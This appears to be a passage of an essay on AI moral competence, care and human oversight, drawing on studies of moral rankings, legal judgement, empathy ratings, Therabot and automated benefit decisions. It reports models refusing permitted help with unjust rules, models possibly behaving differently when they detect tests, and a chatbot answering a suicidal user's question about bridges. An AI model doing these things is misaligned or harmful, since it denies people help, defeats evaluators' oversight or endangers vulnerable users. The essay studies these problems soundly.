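A model might do well on all these tests by imitating the way people write about ethics. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) calls this the facsimile problem, and distinguishes moral performance, which means giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which means giving them for the reasons that make them acceptable. An office that uses a model on thousands of files needs competence, because performance on a few hundred test cases is a poor guide to how the model will handle an unusual file. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that under a stronger definition of competence, which also requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, no current model is competent, whatever it scores.

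*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a minimal test of whether a model weighs moral considerations at all. Suppose a model must choose between three military targets. Attacking the first would force civilians to watch people die, attacking the second would damage an ally's tanks, and attacking the third would destroy a religious site. If the model rates the first attack worse than the second, the second worse than the third, and the third worse than the first, no ranking of how bad the attacks are could have produced all three answers, even if the model gave a good justification for each.

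Wasson and colleagues gave five models pairs of short descriptions to choose between, each showing a violation of a different moral value, such as loyalty, fairness or protection from physical harm. They used six levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders, which made 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. In 36 of the 60 sets, the values could be ranked so that the model's choices matched the ranking at least half the time for every pair. The choices matched a ranking at least 90% of the time for every pair in only 8 sets, 6 of which came from GPT-5.2.

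Swapping the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking, or the pattern of circles, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of seven violations, but as the second least bad when the order was reversed. An applicant would be right to object if the decision on her claim depended on the order of the paragraphs in her letter.

Averaging hid all this. When Wasson and colleagues pooled each model's answers, four of the five models appeared to have a clear ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at or near the bottom, much as most people rank them. But the pooled rankings matched none of the separate sets of answers behind them. (Similarly, List's panel refused a claim that two of its three members would have paid.) Many studies of models' values rely on such averages.

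The test has limits. Wasson and colleagues recorded each model's first word with its reasoning switched off, and models that reason before answering sometimes give different answers. People's moral choices also shift with the order of the options. Passing the test would be weak evidence of moral judgement, because a system could rank violations consistently by the length of their descriptions.

Other studies find gaps between what models say and what they choose. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) assessed explanations from 13 models on a scale of moral development whose stages run from fear of punishment to universal principles. Most adults reason at around stage four, which centres on law and social order. The models nearly always gave explanations typical of stages five and six, invoking social contracts and human dignity. Some gave these explanations for choices that fit much lower stages.

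There may be a similar gap between identifying morally relevant facts and weighing them. Zhu and Lazar cite work in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent. Lazar describes a separate experiment with 1,000 generated cases in which distractions barely affected which morally relevant facts the models identified. Both results could be right, because a model might identify that the overtime is from last year however angry the letter is, but give that fact less weight when the letter is angry.

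Even the cases without distractions make the task easy because, as Lazar remarks, anyone who has reduced a real situation to fewer than 500 words has already picked out most of what matters. The officials in the rent office had three payslips and no paragraph explaining that the case depended on one of them. Lazar's group has begun testing models on video, where most of what the camera records is irrelevant, but it doesn't yet claim to know how good they are.

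A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. A short dilemma with two neat options looks like an exam question, and a model that has read thousands of papers about such dilemmas could easily recognise it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. A language model could do something similar without anyone having planned it, because training may have rewarded careful answers to questions that look like exams. Lazar mentions test detection as an obstacle to testing models on more extreme cases of injustice. For a different purpose, he suggests building tests from records of real work in which something morally important happened. That would help here too, because those records would look less like a test.

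### The judge who feels no sympathy

The studies so far treat sensitivity to irrelevant details as a flaw, but people disagree about which details are irrelevant. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case came in four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or not and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it.

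Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, and the same had been true of law students. The judges were swayed by sympathy rather than precedent. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model into deciding more like the judges, but failed. They describe it as a formalist judge, meaning one who sticks to the legal rules.

Some lawyers would call that an improvement. Coan and Surden (2025) note that formalists since at least Jeremy Bentham have hoped to make law more predictable by limiting the subjectivity of judges. If two men have done the same thing, one shouldn't win his appeal merely because he is more likeable. On this view, the model and the students were right to ignore likeability, and the judges had picked up a bad habit of considering it.

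A judge who always followed precedent and never noticed hardship would have gone on approving the Dutch repayment demands. The judges who eventually ruled against those demands could have done so without feeling sorry for anyone, by asking whether the law required such harsh results, though the families' suffering was a good reason to ask.

When deciding whether to show mercy, a good judge considers whether the defendant was forced to commit the crime at gunpoint, because that bears on what he did, and ignores whether he has a pleasant face. An experiment that makes a defendant more or less sympathetic overall cannot show whether GPT-4o lacks mercy or is only resistant to charm. To find out, researchers would have to vary the defendant's circumstances and his charm separately.

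In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a post based on the same study, Posner and Saran conclude that AI should support human judges rather than try to replicate them, because human judgement has something that AI by its nature cannot copy. That conclusion goes well beyond their evidence, which comes from one model, now old. Clever prompts didn't change that model's behaviour, but different training might have.

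Formalism would at least be predictable, but it isn't clear that models are. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) tested how models interpret legal language and found that changing the format of a question could lead to a very different reading. A judge who ignored sympathy but was swayed by formatting would be cold, as formalism's critics complain, and would also lack the consistency that its supporters want.

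### Rules that deserve to be broken

Good judgement sometimes means declining to apply a rule. Palmen did this when she told her managers that they had treated families wrongly. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested whether models can tell a rule that deserves obedience from one that doesn't. They generated 1,290 requests for help in getting round a rule, which might come from a government, a landlord, a school or an algorithm. In some requests the rule was fair, while in the rest it was unjust or absurd, someone had imposed it without the right to do so, officials applied it unfairly, or the person had a good reason for an exception. They excluded cases in which a reasonable person could defend the rule, and cases in which the method of evasion, such as forgery, gave a model another reason to refuse.

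They then put the requests to 18 model versions from seven families, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. The models refused 75.4 per cent of the requests about indefensible rules. They engaged with what was wrong with the rule in 57.5 per cent of cases, so they often recognised the problem and still refused.

Models differed a good deal. According to Lazar, OpenAI's models refused to help at nearly the same high rate whether the rule was fair or not, and Grok was about equally willing to help in both cases. Claude and Gemini were better at telling fair rules from unfair ones. Lazar thinks the fault lies in how companies train models to behave, not in what the models can understand. If so, it should be fixable, but much of the evidence comes from his own group, and other researchers have yet to test his explanation.

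A model can be right to refuse to help someone break a bad rule, because it gets only one side of the story, from a person who wants something. If it is told that a landlord's rule is unfair, it cannot visit the building or ring the landlord. A friend who gave the same advice would know the person and would be advising only them. A model that accepted such stories too readily would make the same mistake in thousands of tenancies.

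The experiment also concerns advisers, whose position differs from an official's. If a model in the rent office began paying people above the income ceiling because it judged the ceiling unjust, it would be making a decision that belongs to elected politicians. Palmen wrote a memo rather than paying the families herself. A model could reasonably do the same, applying the rule and reporting that it had begun to produce absurd results, though this would help only if somebody read the report.

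### Choices that have no best answer

A machine with good judgement would also need to know when the relevant considerations don't settle a choice. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, says that current AI design leaves no room for what she calls hard choices, in which the options can be compared but are neither better or worse than each other nor equally good. She describes such options as "on a par". Whether to become a doctor or an architect may be such a choice, because each is better in some ways and the two are similar in overall value.

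Two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they aren't equal. Suppose a city can afford either a hostel with 40 beds for homeless teenagers or a clinic that would treat 60 more kidney patients. The council compares them carefully and thinks neither is better. If they were equal, any small improvement to one would make it the better option, so a hostel with 41 beds would be better than the clinic. But one more bed doesn't seem to make the hostel better, so the original options weren't equal. They can still be compared, because a hostel with 400 beds would clearly be better than the clinic.

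This affects what a machine should do. Chang thinks the council could flip a coin if it didn't know which option was better and had no way to find out, or if the options could not be compared at all. But she holds that when options are on a par, that relation never justifies flipping a coin. In her wider work she argues that people can instead commit themselves to one option and so give themselves a reason for it. A machine could toss a coin, but it is up to the city to make such a commitment, for example to being the kind of city that looks after its homeless teenagers.

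Chang therefore proposes designing machines to recognise hard choices and bring in a human to make them. Danaher would want the opposite in at least some of these cases, because he would sometimes let a machine make a tragic choice so that no doctor has to bear the burden of it. Chang's arrangement does use people sparingly. *Practical Judgment* treats judgement as a resource that people use up during the day, so officials would have more left for difficult files if a machine handled the routine ones.

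Parity also complicates the test for circular choices. Someone forced to choose might pick the 40-bed hostel over the clinic, the clinic over the 41-bed hostel, and the 41-bed hostel over the 40-bed one. These choices are circular, even though the person never picks a worse option over a better one. A model that fails Wasson and colleagues' test may therefore have faced some hard choices that it couldn't mark as hard, because the test allowed only two answers. But parity can hardly explain why physical harm dropped from the worst violation to nearly the least bad.

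Building such a machine would be difficult, since from outside, a system that judges two options to be on a par looks like one that doesn't know which is better. A system might be certain that one option is better but put the probability that it is the hostel at 50 per cent. An extra bed might raise that to 51 per cent, so a small improvement would leave the system undecided, just as it would if the options were on a par. More information would help to distinguish the two cases, because good figures on what happens to the teenagers and the patients should reduce the system's uncertainty, but options that are on a par would remain so.

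A machine would also need preferences steady enough to be worth examining. Lazar's group took statements that could describe the outcome of a choice and wrote seven versions of each, each clearly better than the last. When the versions are compared with an unrelated statement, a coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. The best models did this between 70 and 80 per cent of the time, and a model without the usual final training did it 10 per cent of the time. If a model like that shows no clear preference between the hostel and the clinic, the council cannot yet tell whether the choice is hard or the model's preferences are inconsistent.

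The proposal covers only the choices that a machine classifies as hard. The rent claim was probably not a hard choice in Chang's sense, because there is a good case for leaving out the overtime once someone sees that it belongs to last year. Software that missed this would calculate an average above the ceiling, classify the case as easy and refuse her claim without calling anyone.

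## Whether care has to be felt

Software that ignored last year's overtime would have judged the woman's claim well. If it still had to refuse her on other grounds, she could complain that nobody cared what became of her. The kind official in the original example also refused her, but he phoned her with advice and made a note to follow it up. Software could send the same advice by letter, and a reminder a month later. If she gets help with her rent either way, it is hard to say what the official added.

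### Noticing, taking on, helping and checking

The political theorist Joan Tronto divided care into four phases in her 1993 book *Moral Boundaries*. Somebody notices a need, somebody takes responsibility for it, somebody does the work of meeting it, and the person who gets the help responds, which shows whether it worked. One person can do all of this, but in a hospital or a benefits office, different people often handle different phases.

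Suppose a man of 84 has hardly eaten since his wife died. A sensor could detect, without feeling anything, that he rarely opens his fridge, but it would miss that he has stopped shaving. His daughter might notice, because she worries about him and so looks for signs of trouble that she could not have listed beforehand. Worry directs attention well, but other things may too. A system trained on thousands of similar cases might pick up signs that she would miss.

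Whoever takes responsibility for his meals will be at fault if he goes hungry. Software can assign the job and remind whoever forgets it, but a person or an organisation still has to answer for the arrangement. Whoever does this need not feel very much, and an unsentimental council officer could do it well.

If he needs help getting to the table, meeting the need takes a body, though a robot's body might be enough. The students interviewed in *Nursing Students' Experiences With Artificial Intelligence* (2026) saw touch and eye contact as part of care itself, and doubted that AI could provide them. If he has stopped eating because he can't bear to eat alone, even a perfect kitchen robot won't help. Checking the result partly means weighing him every week, but it may also take someone who suspects that he praises the meals and then throws them away.

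Much of care therefore requires only reliable conduct. But reliable conduct is not enough when the man lacks another person's concern, and people disagree about how often this is the case.

### Why feeling might be essential

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather argued in 2022 that care in medicine often has to be felt. *Why care resists coding* (2026), a paper on medical AI, explains that the three regard empathy as a limit in principle, which better engineering would not remove.

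*Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (2024) bases its argument on a division of empathy into three parts. Cognitive empathy means recognising what someone feels, emotional empathy means sharing the feeling, and motivational empathy means being concerned for the person and ready to help. According to the paper, software is likely to do well at cognitive empathy, but present AI has neither of the other two.

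Montemayor and colleagues think that doctors need the emotional part of care, because it guides what they attend to and because patients who sense it confide in them. For example, a patient who has just learned that she has diabetes says she is fine about the injections. Her doctor feels uneasy without knowing why, asks another question, and learns that the patient's father lost a foot to the disease, something a checklist might never have revealed.

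But if feeling matters because it leads the doctor to the right question, a machine that reached the same question another way would do just as well. A machine's lack of feeling would be an obstacle in principle only if the patient needed the doctor's feeling for its own sake.

In 2023 the psychologist Anat Perry offered a reason why people might need care to be felt. Empathy takes effort, and people choose whom to give it to. When a friend listens for an hour that she could have spent on something else, she shows that you matter to her. A chatbot's attention doesn't show this, because the chatbot gives up nothing to listen and would respond to anyone.

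This explains why a friend's visit means more than a card from an insurance company, but it explains professional care less well. A therapist listens because it is her job, and her next client will get the same fifty minutes. Perry could reply that the therapist's attention is still limited and that she can give it wholeheartedly or let her mind wander. Even so, many patients would be content with a therapist who was only attentive and competent.

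That is roughly the reply from people who run health services. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* (2026) argues that the objection that AI cannot feel sets a stronger standard than health care normally does, since health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. Staff often fail to do even this. When heart patients in *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death* (2024) talked about the human side of medicine, they meant doctors' biases, tiredness and mistakes as well as their empathy. Many people can't get an appointment at all. The United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). For them, a machine that responds attentively may be much better than nothing,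 though not necessarily as good as a person who cares.

The philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe has proposed designing care robots around the values in Tronto's phases: attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. Designers would first study how a practice, such as lifting a patient out of bed, expresses these values, and then ask how a robot would affect them. A robot that lifts patients by itself spares the nurse's back but may take her out of the room. A powered frame that she wears also spares her back, and she still holds the patient and watches his face. Van Wynsberghe's proposal doesn't require anyone to decide whether a robot could care, because the nurse still provides the care. The proposal is less helpful to a care home that wants a robot because the home can't find enough nurses.

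In *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility*, Sim and Choo (2026) found a similar problem with software that suggests replies to volunteers who support people with mental health problems. Volunteers welcomed prompts that eased the strain. But when the suggestions became too directive, responsibility seemed to move away from the volunteer, and it became harder to see that a person was there.

### The wording and the label

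People may feel that someone cares because of a message's wording or because of who they think wrote it. *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, separates these two effects. Participants described a difficult situation in their lives and received a reply from either another person or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot. The researchers told some participants the truth about who had written the reply and misled others. In total, 456 people rated the reply they received.

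Bing Chat's replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from Bing Chat. USC (2024), the university where the researchers worked, reports that the two effects were similar in size and roughly cancelled out. cjleelab's *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean teaching page that re-analyses the study's data, gives a partial eta squared of 0.047 for the real source and 0.063 for the label. This statistic measures the share of variation in ratings that a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside, so each accounted for roughly a twentieth. The AI label lowered ratings by about the same amount whether a person or Bing Chat had written the reply.

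The human writers in that experiment had no training. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared GPT-4 with people who should have been better at writing compassionate replies. In four experiments, 556 participants read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each followed by one human reply and one from GPT-4. In the first experiment, the human replies came from the five most compassionate of ten writers. Readers still rated GPT-4's replies as more compassionate, by 4.08 to 3.50 on a five-point scale (d = 0.73). Cohen's d measures the gap between two averages relative to the usual spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

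In the third experiment, five volunteers from a Toronto crisis line wrote the human replies. GPT-4's replies scored 0.83 points higher when readers did not know who had written each reply, and 0.38 points higher when they did. The crisis line trains its volunteers to talk to callers on the telephone, but in the experiment they wrote to invented people. Readers rated their replies no higher than those of the untrained writers, so the task may not have drawn much on their training. The readers were also onlookers who did not need comforting themselves.

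*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote all the replies to people's own emotional situations, but the researchers attributed some to a human. People found the supposedly human replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. Those who suspected that the human had used AI were less impressed by the replies. The label mattered most for replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings or caring about them.

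These results are consistent if people respond both to the wording and to what they believe about the writer. Yin and colleagues found that the chatbot's better wording roughly offset the effect of its label. In the Toronto comparison, GPT-4's wording gave it such a large advantage that it still led after the label removed more than half of it. Rubin and colleagues removed differences in authorship from the comparison, which isolated the effect of the label.

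Labelling a response as AI-generated does not always matter so much. In the first experiment of *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked 641 people to rate advice for a friend who might be about to break up with a partner. Participants preferred GPT-4's advice to human-written advice overall (d = 0.41) and thought it showed more understanding (d = 0.50) and more motivation to engage with the friend (d = 0.34). They did not rate GPT-4 higher than the human writers on sharing the friend's feelings. Labelling the advice as AI-generated had no statistically significant effect by the study's strict standard, although every average was slightly lower with that label. People may care less about who wrote a sympathetic message when it is meant for someone else. The onlookers in the Toronto comparison did react to the labels, but they saw a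 human reply and an AI reply side by side, which may have drawn their attention to the difference.

People also don't always choose what they rate most highly. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) had participants imagine events such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had just died. Participants then chose a reply from one of two piles, truthfully marked "human" and "AI". In the first three studies they chose the human pile 57.1, 57.8 and 62.1 per cent of the time. Yet they rated the AI replies higher, by 0.89 points on a seven-point scale in the first study, where GPT-4o wrote them. The gap was only about 0.2 in the third, which reused replies from GPT-4, the Toronto volunteers and other writers chosen for their compassion.

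This preference is mild, and nearly everyone in the first study tried the AI pile at least once. The ratings may also depend on which events people chose AI for, since they rated only the replies they had picked. The preference seems to be stronger when people want emotional engagement, which Rubin and colleagues' participants consistently sought from a human. Festor and colleagues, describing that research, note that some would wait considerably longer for a human reply even when AI could reply at once.

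Wenger and colleagues also asked how much effort the writer seemed to have made, and participants thought more effort had gone into the AI replies than the human ones. In the second study, each extra point of perceived effort was associated with a full point more of perceived empathy for human replies, but only 0.59 of a point for AI replies. This gives Perry's view some support, because effort counted for more when it came from someone who could have chosen not to make it. But participants saw more effort in the replies that nobody had worked on, so the way a message reads is a poor guide to how much effort its writer made.

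### When it helps that nobody is judging

A listener's lack of feelings can sometimes be an advantage. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, asked 600 American workers to imagine that their supervisor had been rude to them for arriving late. All heard the same recorded message of support, but some believed it came from a colleague and others believed it came from AI. The AI group was less afraid that the listener would judge them (d = 0.44) and less anxious (d = 0.57). A second study with 1,099 people found the same pattern when the human was a stranger on a support line.

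These were minor slights, and the researchers measured the effects straight away, so the result may not apply to grief or serious illness. But embarrassment keeps people from getting help. One participant in *Cautious optimism* (2025), a study of public views on medical AI, would not tell a human doctor certain things for fear of being judged. The woman with the overtime might likewise find it easier to tell a machine that she had spent her rent money on her brother's debts, because even a person who cares about her may think less of her.

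These experiments vary what participants believe, so none of them tests whether felt concern does people good. When Rubin and colleagues attributed an AI reply to a human, participants felt better although nobody had felt anything for them. Believing that someone cared was enough to comfort them. The truth may still matter to them, since many would probably be upset to learn that an AI had written the reply.

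### Therabot

A single reply is only a small part of care. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-week trial of Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College in the United States had been developing since 2019. The researchers recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, gave 106 of them Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted users every day for the first four weeks, and for the next four they could use it if they wished.

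Among Therabot users with depression, symptoms fell by 51 per cent on average, and among those with anxiety, by 31 per cent. Concerns about body image and weight fell by 19 per cent in the group at risk of eating disorders. All three groups improved more than the people on the waiting list. Users spent about six hours with Therabot and reported a bond of trust and cooperation similar to the one patients report with human therapists. They often used it in the middle of the night, when few therapists are available.

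If Therabot feels nothing, people can get substantially better without a therapist who feels concern for them. But the percentages include any improvement that would have happened anyway, and the trial compared the conversations only with being on a waiting list, not with another activity. Daily messages from a much simpler program, or six hours of writing in a diary, might have had some of the same effect. Heinz and colleagues call for a trial that compares Therabot with another activity and with the same amount of time in therapy.

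Staff also looked after the users, stepping in 15 times over safety concerns, such as users expressing suicidal thoughts, and correcting 13 inappropriate replies, for example when Therabot gave medical advice. That is about one intervention for every four users, or one for every thousand messages, given an average of 260 messages per user. The trial therefore tested Therabot together with a team that was ready to act, and Heinz told Dartmouth that no generative AI was ready to work entirely on its own in mental health. In July 2026, Jacobson, the trial's senior author, repeated in Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) that nothing replaces in-person care.

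### What a good reply leaves out

A person who cares about you may get in touch when you have said nothing. Therabot's daily prompts did a little of this, and software could easily flag a user who had gone quiet. It would be harder for software to detect a problem in someone who answers every prompt with "fine", though his sister might know that he only says that when something is wrong.

A friend will probably still be there in ten years, although a therapist may not be. A chatbot could keep a longer and more accurate record than either, but the company that runs it may change it or shut it down without giving the user a say. A friend may also give something up for the user, by cancelling a holiday or sleeping on his floor. A chatbot can't, because it has nothing to give up. Most professional care doesn't demand much sacrifice either, so this is a stronger reason to want friends than to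 want human staff.

If Therabot detected signs of suicidal thoughts, it showed a button for calling the emergency services or a crisis line, but the user had to press it. Outside a trial, usually no team reads the messages. In 2025, Moore, Grabb and colleagues tested chatbots with messages that should worry any trained listener. In one, a user who had just lost a job asked about tall bridges in New York. One commercial therapy chatbot expressed sympathy about the job and then answered the question. The same year, McBain and colleagues asked each of three leading chatbots the same 30 questions about suicide 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude did not directly answer the questions that clinicians considered most dangerous, but the chatbots were inconsistent on intermediate-risk questions.

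The bridge reply was kindly worded and would have scored quite well for sympathy, but the chatbot failed to connect the two halves of the message. A system could learn to make that connection without feeling anything, and newer models may well handle this example better, particularly now that it is famous. But after a system recognises danger, somebody still has to decide what to do.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, or 150 in every 100,000. Suppose a detector identifies 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it would raise 135 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. If each alarm sent police to someone's door, the system would frighten about seven people for every one it might save, and others would learn not to confide in it.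 A trained person could ring first and ask a few questions, which would catch most of the false alarms, but employing enough people to make these calls costs money that a company may prefer to save.

### Whether simulated concern deceives

Chatbots often produce sentences such as "I'm so sorry, I can feel how painful this is". *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* describes such claims of shared feeling as untruthful, however eloquent. Wenger and colleagues report that some critics go further and call them deceptive. Others reply that it matters more whether the person feels comforted and understood than whether the empathy is real.

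A false sentence doesn't deceive people who know how to take it. For example, nobody believes that a birthday card is fond of them. Some people seem to treat chatbots similarly. One man in *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* (2025) said he "felt cared for and listened to" by ChatGPT, although he knew he wasn't talking to a human. Another, a 20-year-old who had lost his father, said it responded like a human who "genuinely cared", which led him to open up more, though he also knew there was no real human behind the messages.

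It is hard to tell whether ChatGPT deceived the second man. He had no false belief about what it was, but he may have confided in it partly because it seemed to care, and he might have held back if he had kept in mind that it probably didn't. People can know something and still not act on it. A useful test is whether the person would make the same choices while keeping the facts in mind. Someone who chats to an app to pass a sleepless night probably would, but someone who stops seeing her friends because the app is always kinder might not. A person with dementia may be unable to keep the facts in mind. Festor and colleagues warn that companies have designed many AI tools to keep people engaged, which gives the companies a reason to encourage the confusion.

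Designers could avoid much of the problem by leaving out false claims to have feelings. A chatbot can tell a bereaved man that many people find the first months the hardest, and ask who is with him this week, without pretending to grieve. Leaving out the pretence might reduce comfort less than people expect. Rubin and colleagues found that labelling replies as AI-written did the most damage to those that shared feelings and expressed care, so the false claims are also the sentences that lose the most effect when people know an AI wrote them.

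Passing off a chatbot's sympathy as one's own is a different kind of deception. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), people rated advice as less empathic if they thought AI had written it than if they thought a human had (d = 0.27). They rated it just as low if they thought a human had written it with AI's help. In Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, Perry warns that messages may stop seeming sincere once people assume that AI writes all of them. People who write their own messages would then be doubted because of those who don't. If an official spent half an hour on a kind letter about the overtime, the woman might assume that software wrote it, so he would do better to ring her.

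## Whether the human in the loop supplies what is expected

Arguments for keeping a person in charge usually assume a good official, such as the one who rings the woman about her overtime. But an office that buys software may give her case to someone who sees "refuse" on a screen, has sixty more files to finish that day and must explain himself to a manager whenever he disagrees with the software. If he doesn't answer for the refusal, judge her case or care what happens to her, adding him doesn't address her complaints.

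### Agreeing with the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation and overlook evidence against it. A reviewer with this bias may act on a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

Experts are prone to automation bias too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and sort them into standard categories by how suspicious they looked. The radiologists also saw a category supposedly suggested by an AI system, and the researchers had made some of these suggestions wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82.3 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent. All of them could see the mammograms, so they had the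 evidence they needed to disagree.

A reviewer who usually defers to the software isn't necessarily careless. If the software is right more often than he is, he will make fewer mistakes by following it. But then his signature adds nothing to the software's answer, and the person affected still hasn't had anyone look at their case.

Lack of time can have the same effect. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on a system at Cigna, an American health insurer, that checked whether the diagnosis on a claim matched the tests and treatments the company would pay for. Company doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the process helped it pay for routine care faster. On ProPublica's figures, the refusals took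 about 100 hours of doctors' time, whereas five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 75 doctors over the same two months.

### A target for agreement

An employer can also penalise employees for disagreeing with a program. NaviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, used a program called nH Predict to forecast how many days of nursing-home care or rehabilitation an older patient would need after leaving hospital. Its case managers dealt with patients and their nursing homes. In November 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news site, reported that managers had told these employees to keep patients' stays within 3 per cent of the forecast, and later within 1 per cent. Employees who missed the target risked losing their jobs.

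If the forecast is 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average across all of an employee's patients, she could give one patient more time only by giving another less. She might notice and care that a patient still couldn't climb his own stairs, but she would have to weigh that against her job.

A class action in a federal court in Minnesota, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, began the same month. According to the complaint, Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle, the insurer stopped paying for his therapy after 19 days, and his family then paid for his care for about a year, until he died. The complaint also alleges that more than 90 per cent of appealed refusals were reversed, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. On those figures, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals, and nobody would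 review the other 9,980. The patients who appeal may well have the strongest cases, so the share of all refusals that were wrong could be lower than 90 per cent.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, saying that the program is a guide and that doctors decide according to Medicare's criteria. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the claims for breach of contract and bad faith continue. The insurer had promised in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions, so the remaining dispute is partly about whether it kept that promise. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true. If they are, a doctor's name on the refusal would not be enough to keep the promise, because the patient had paid for a doctor's judgement.

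### Blame without control

A reviewer with little influence over a decision can still take the blame for it. Madeleine Elish (2019) calls such a person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator may take the blame, which protects the technology.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, had been looking at her phone. American crash investigators blamed her inattention but also criticised Uber. The car had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash but had not classified her as a pedestrian crossing its path. Uber had turned off the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's self-driving system was in control, and had reduced the crew from two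 people to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Vasquez was at fault, but Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly. She had to watch a machine that nearly always worked and react within seconds when it didn't. Although she could explain why she looked away, she could not explain why the system failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle.

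Something similar can happen between organisations. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by British MPs and peers, criticises how powerful developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to spot risks or prevent harm. A small council, for example, might be held liable for software it could not inspect or change.

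*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people still feel responsible when a machine limits their choices. In a simulation, 274 participants watched ten short videos from a delivery drone. Each time the drone got into difficulty, such as in bad weather, they had seven seconds to choose an action or reject all those on offer. Some participants could choose from all six actions. For others, a simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or only one. Participants with one option felt less morally responsible than those in the other groups, who felt about equally responsible. Participants also chose more accurately only when they had a single option, and removing four of the six actions made no significant difference to accuracy.

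This is a problem for anyone who wants human oversight to provide both safety and responsibility. The drones were safest when the overseers had nothing to decide, but those overseers felt the least responsible. A designer could keep overseers feeling responsible by leaving them a second option, even a useless one. Faas and colleagues warn of this and argue that such pseudo-choices should not satisfy the law.

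Participants rated their responsibility just after the last video, in which every action led to a crash. Those who had been given a choice tended to accept responsibility even though they could not have saved that drone. They had probably also crashed more drones in the earlier videos, which may explain some of the difference. The experiment measured only how responsible people felt, and a conscientious employee can feel responsible for something she could not have prevented.

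### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency offers a rare chance to compare decisions made by software alone with decisions that involved staff. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the agency's MiDAS software flagged 53,633 cases as benefit fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The software decided many of these cases by itself, and staff had some part in the rest.

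The state then reviewed 22,427 of the findings and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93 per cent (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017). The Associated Press (2017) reports that the computer had handled these cases alone. The agency next turned to about 28,000 cases with some staff involvement. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of them and reversed 6,872, or 47.5 per cent (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017).

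Later totals put the error rate at 85 per cent for 40,195 cases decided by computer alone and 44 per cent for 22,589 cases with some human involvement, or about 70 per cent overall. A headline from SBAM, a small business association in the state, gives a similar overall figure of nearly 70 per cent. WDET's *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud* (2017) applies the 85 per cent to all the original fraud findings, which is probably a mistake.

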